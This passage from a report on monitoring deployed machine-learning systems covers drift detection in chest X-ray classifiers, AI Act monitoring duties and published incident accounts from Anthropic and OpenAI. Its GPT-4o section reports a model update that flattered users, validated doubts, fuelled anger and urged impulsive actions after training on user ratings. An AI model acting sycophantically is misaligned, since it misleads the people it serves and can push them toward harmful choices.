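Suppose the factory's error rate rises from 2% to 4% and a retrain costs as much as 200 errors. Retraining is worthwhile if the new model removes the extra errors and remains useful for at least 10,000 parts, or five days. This policy beat the full framework on 10 of 13 streams when a retrain cost as much as 1 or 10 errors. When it cost as much as 100, the framework did better on five.

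### What regulators ask for

European rules on monitoring in aviation are still partly at the proposal stage. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

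The conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. According to Valentin and colleagues, EASA's guidance for AI that assists or works with people goes further and calls for monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Drift alarms alone would be weak evidence of compliance, because they don't measure performance. The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December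 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

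## What have monitors caught and missed in production?

Few people have measured how well a monitor works in service. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report tests in live production. Some of the most detailed public accounts of particular failures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which explained to their users what had gone wrong. For hospitals, the best evidence comes from researchers who ran monitors on old records.

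### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached Canadian hospitals in March 2020, doctors knew that the mix of chest X-rays had changed. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether a monitor would have detected the change too. They used 239,235 X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after the disease arrived, and a classifier that looks for 14 conditions. They tracked the classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without it, averaged over the conditions. They also ran a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the classifier's outputs combined with image features from an autoencoder.

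AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. The drift test detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues did not correct its p-values for repeated testing, so a hospital that used the test continuously would also get some alarms by chance.

Judged by AUROC alone, the alarm was a false warning of harm. But Kore and colleagues argue that a drift alarm should prompt a hospital to measure accuracy again, which is useful where diagnoses take weeks to confirm and labels are expensive. They also show that an average can hide harm. When they raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

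AUROC also misses changes in scores that don't alter how patients rank. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more patients cross the threshold for a positive result.

An alarm from a monitor on a model's internal values doesn't alone establish that any prediction has changed. In a controlled test from October 2026, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways and gave them to two public classifiers (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*). A monitor on the classifiers' internal values raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one on their outputs in 52%. The researchers then changed the internal values in a way that left every output the same. In all six of these trials, the internal monitor raised an alarm and the output monitor did not.

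Sample size was a serious obstacle in the hospital data. Kore and colleagues raised the share of male patients in samples of different sizes. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05, but only after a 40% increase in that share. A clinic that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also varied by age group. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but the increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

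### Three faults in running Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the version called Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load among servers increased this share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.
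- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (pieces of text) that made no sense in context. A few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **Missing tokens.** A change to the code that picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause.

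Anthropic's normal checks missed the decline that users described. These checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred.

The early complaints looked like normal variation, so the company opened its investigation only in late August. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

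The first fault was hard to detect in an average because it affected so few requests. Suppose that 10% of answers are poor when requests are routed correctly and 30% are poor when requests are misrouted (both rates are invented). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of poor answers rises from 10% to 10.16%, and detecting that rise takes about 220,000 scored answers by the earlier formula for one fixed test. If 16% are misrouted, the overall rate rises to 13.2%, and detecting the rise takes about 590 scored answers.

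The harm was much easier to see in individual users' results. A user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one misrouted message. A monitor that compared users would have had a better chance of catching the problem than one that averaged over all requests.

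Engineers could also have looked for the fault without judging any answers. Counting the short requests that reached the long-input servers would probably have revealed the misrouting on the first day. Unexpected characters are also easy to count, and Anthropic has since added tests for them to its release process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

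### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations of the new version looked good before release, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the trial users had liked it.

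After the release, OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its account, OpenAI does not identify any one of the three sources as decisive.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured the wrong thing. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it concedes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its user trials included the same kind of rating as one of their measures, so training could make the model more sycophantic while improving its trial results. This breaks Kaakai and Raffi's rule that a monitor should not share a failure mode with the component it monitors.

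The testers' unease was the only warning from a different source. OpenAI now calls its decision to release the model anyway "the wrong call" and says it will let such judgements block a release even when the metrics look good.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model.

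On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had already shown a slight loss of quality, but the company wrongly expected users to prefer shorter waits to higher quality, so the error was in its judgment rather than its monitoring.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Engineers meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but the program cleared it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive.

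The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most terminal sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The bug had a measurable effect. When the program dropped old reasoning, later requests could no longer reuse stored computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An alarm on the rate of reuse might have pointed engineers to the bug sooner, although that rate can also fall for many harmless reasons.

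The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". This confirms that the complaints were serious, but Anthropic's own account is the only evidence of what caused the problems.

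The company had promised more sensitive evaluations after the faults of 2025, but when new faults appeared, its evaluations again failed to reproduce them at first. The company may still have kept its promise, because the new faults were in a different place. They didn't affect the API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude, so a quality check there could have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

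### What led to each discovery

The table covers the seven faults in the companies' accounts. The last column shows the time from the day the fault began to the day the company deployed a fix or started to undo the change.

| Fault | What prompted the response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | Users' complaints | 30 |
| Corrupted characters | Users' complaints | 8 |
| Missing tokens, in the small model Haiku 3.5 | Not stated | about 10 |
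| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Usage, internal signals and user feedback | 4 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | Users' complaints | 34 |
| Repeated clearing of old reasoning | Users' complaints | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | A broader evaluation during the investigation | 4 |

Neither company says that an automatic alarm led to any of these discoveries, although OpenAI's "internal signals" may have included one. An evaluation provided the deciding evidence against the brevity instruction, but engineers ran it because complaints had already led to an investigation. The missing-token fault lasted in an older model, Opus 3, until 12 September, when Anthropic undid the change after noticing user reports that matched the bug.

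Delayed labels played no reported part. A hospital can eventually compare a prediction with a diagnosis, but a language model's open-ended answers rarely get labels. Manual review gave a warning in one case, when OpenAI's testers noticed the change in tone before release.

Users are slow and noisy monitors, and they can catch errors only in output that they see and can judge. A programmer notices when a coding tool keeps repeating itself, but a driver can't know that a classifier misread a photograph of a bad weld in the car. In the invented factory, the closest equivalent to a complaint is a customer returning a faulty part, perhaps months later, and no customer would report the sound parts that the classifier had rejected.

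Asking users for more feedback may not help much. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The share of bad ratings would then overstate the share of bad answers. A sudden rise in complaints could still be informative if users' tendency to complain had not changed.

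### What people who run monitors find difficult

The workshop was one of three that NIST held in April and May 2025. The first had 33 participants from federal agencies, the second 26 outside experts and the third 157 people from a consortium that NIST runs. These add up to 216, although Rao and colleagues put the total above 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted statements from the workshops and papers by topic. The resulting report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, records what people find difficult. It does not measure how often monitors fail, and it deals mainly with generative AI.

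Some difficulties concern whether a system still works as intended. The most basic is missing ground truth, which can leave an evaluator with no reliable way to tell whether a language model's answer is right.

Participants also asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance, and wanted thresholds for how far a system could depart from it before someone had to act. Anthropic's trouble with the early complaints is an example of why a baseline is needed, since a company has to know how much complaints normally vary before it can tell that they have risen.

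Participants asked how to detect that a model has become stale, and what happens to drift monitoring when engineers respond to alarms more quickly, since the reference values need updating after each retraining. Some changes in performance appear only over long periods, so detecting them requires storing more records and keeping them comparable. One participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly.

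Statements about how people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may be neglecting human interaction. The GPT-4o case is consistent with this, because the fault was in how the model responded to people and OpenAI had no release test for it.

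### What researchers study and what companies use

Naveed and colleagues look more broadly at monitoring for all kinds of machine learning. They left out methods with no evidence of real-world use, so their counts exclude the many detectors that researchers have tried only on benchmarks.

In the 94 sources reviewed, the most common detection methods are fixed thresholds, distances between distributions, hand-written rules and language models used as judges. Significance tests and trained classifiers also appear, but checks on subgroups get less attention. Companies mostly use rules to check data quality, for example to catch missing values or a changed format. Only two of the sources describe monitoring for concept drift.

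Academic papers concentrate on data quality, drift and accuracy in conventional models. Commercial sources supply most of the material on language-model judges and on tracing the steps of AI agents. But 39 of the 57 non-academic sources are websites for monitoring tools, which are better evidence of what companies sell than of what their customers use. One vendor claims more than 4,000 teams as users and another says it has monitored over 10 billion predictions, but these figures don't measure how many failures the tools caught.

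The review also counts how many sources report each difficulty and how many offer something to address it:

| Difficulty | Sources that report it | Sources that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between goals, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Late or missing labels | 15 | 8 |
| Linking technical metrics to business results | 10 | 3 |
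| Setting thresholds and avoiding poor alerts | 15 | 19 |
| Telling drift from ordinary variation | 9 | 18 |
| Corrupted or changed data in pipelines | 7 | 10 |

Twice as many sources offer help with drift as report it as a difficulty. For missing labels, about twice as many report the difficulty as offer help. The most commonly reported difficulty, in 31 sources, is finding which part of a system caused a problem. This was hard in the Claude cases, for example, because several faults overlapped and each produced different symptoms.

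These counts are a rough guide to what matters. A source counts as addressing a difficulty if it deals with even a small aspect of it. Two thirds of the reported difficulties come from papers and websites that present an approach or tool, and their writers have a reason to mention the problems it solves. The rest come from interviews, surveys, focus groups and a workshop with practitioners.

In those sources, software usually runs the detection checks and sends the alerts, while people choose what to watch, set up the checks and investigate the alarms. An alarm prevents harm only if someone finds the cause and acts on it, so the nine live evaluations leave a lot untested even when a detector does well. Few evaluations in the whole review measure whether monitoring helped the engineers or the business.

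### Failures missing from the record

The published cases are faults that passed the checks and later became obvious. A company has little reason to write about a fault that a check stopped before release, since users never saw it, and nobody can write about a fault that went unnoticed. The seven faults therefore don't show that automatic monitors catch nothing.

The same public record of faults can result whether automatic checks stop 90% of faults or none. Suppose a company has 100 faults in a year and its checks stop 90. Users notice six of the other ten, and the company publishes accounts of two of those six. The public record would contain the same two faults if only ten had occurred and the checks had stopped none.

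Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says in its 2025 account that it does not usually share this level of technical detail and did so because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Rao and colleagues report that one participant said the incidents people track depend heavily on news coverage. Public databases of AI incidents don't solve this, because each uses its own inclusion criteria.

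The record is therefore tilted towards products with many vocal users. Claude Code's customers are programmers who can describe a fault precisely and sometimes reproduce it, and Anthropic thanks them for doing so. A bank's credit model or a factory's inspection camera has no similar group of users to report its faults.

Engineers find some faults only because they are investigating a larger one. On Google Cloud, the 2025 misrouting affected fewer than four requests in a million, far too few for complaints or an average quality score to reveal. Engineers could measure it because they already knew what to look for. They also suspected that the missing-token fault had affected Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on that model and undid the change as a precaution. Nobody knows how many of the model's answers the fault spoiled, if any.
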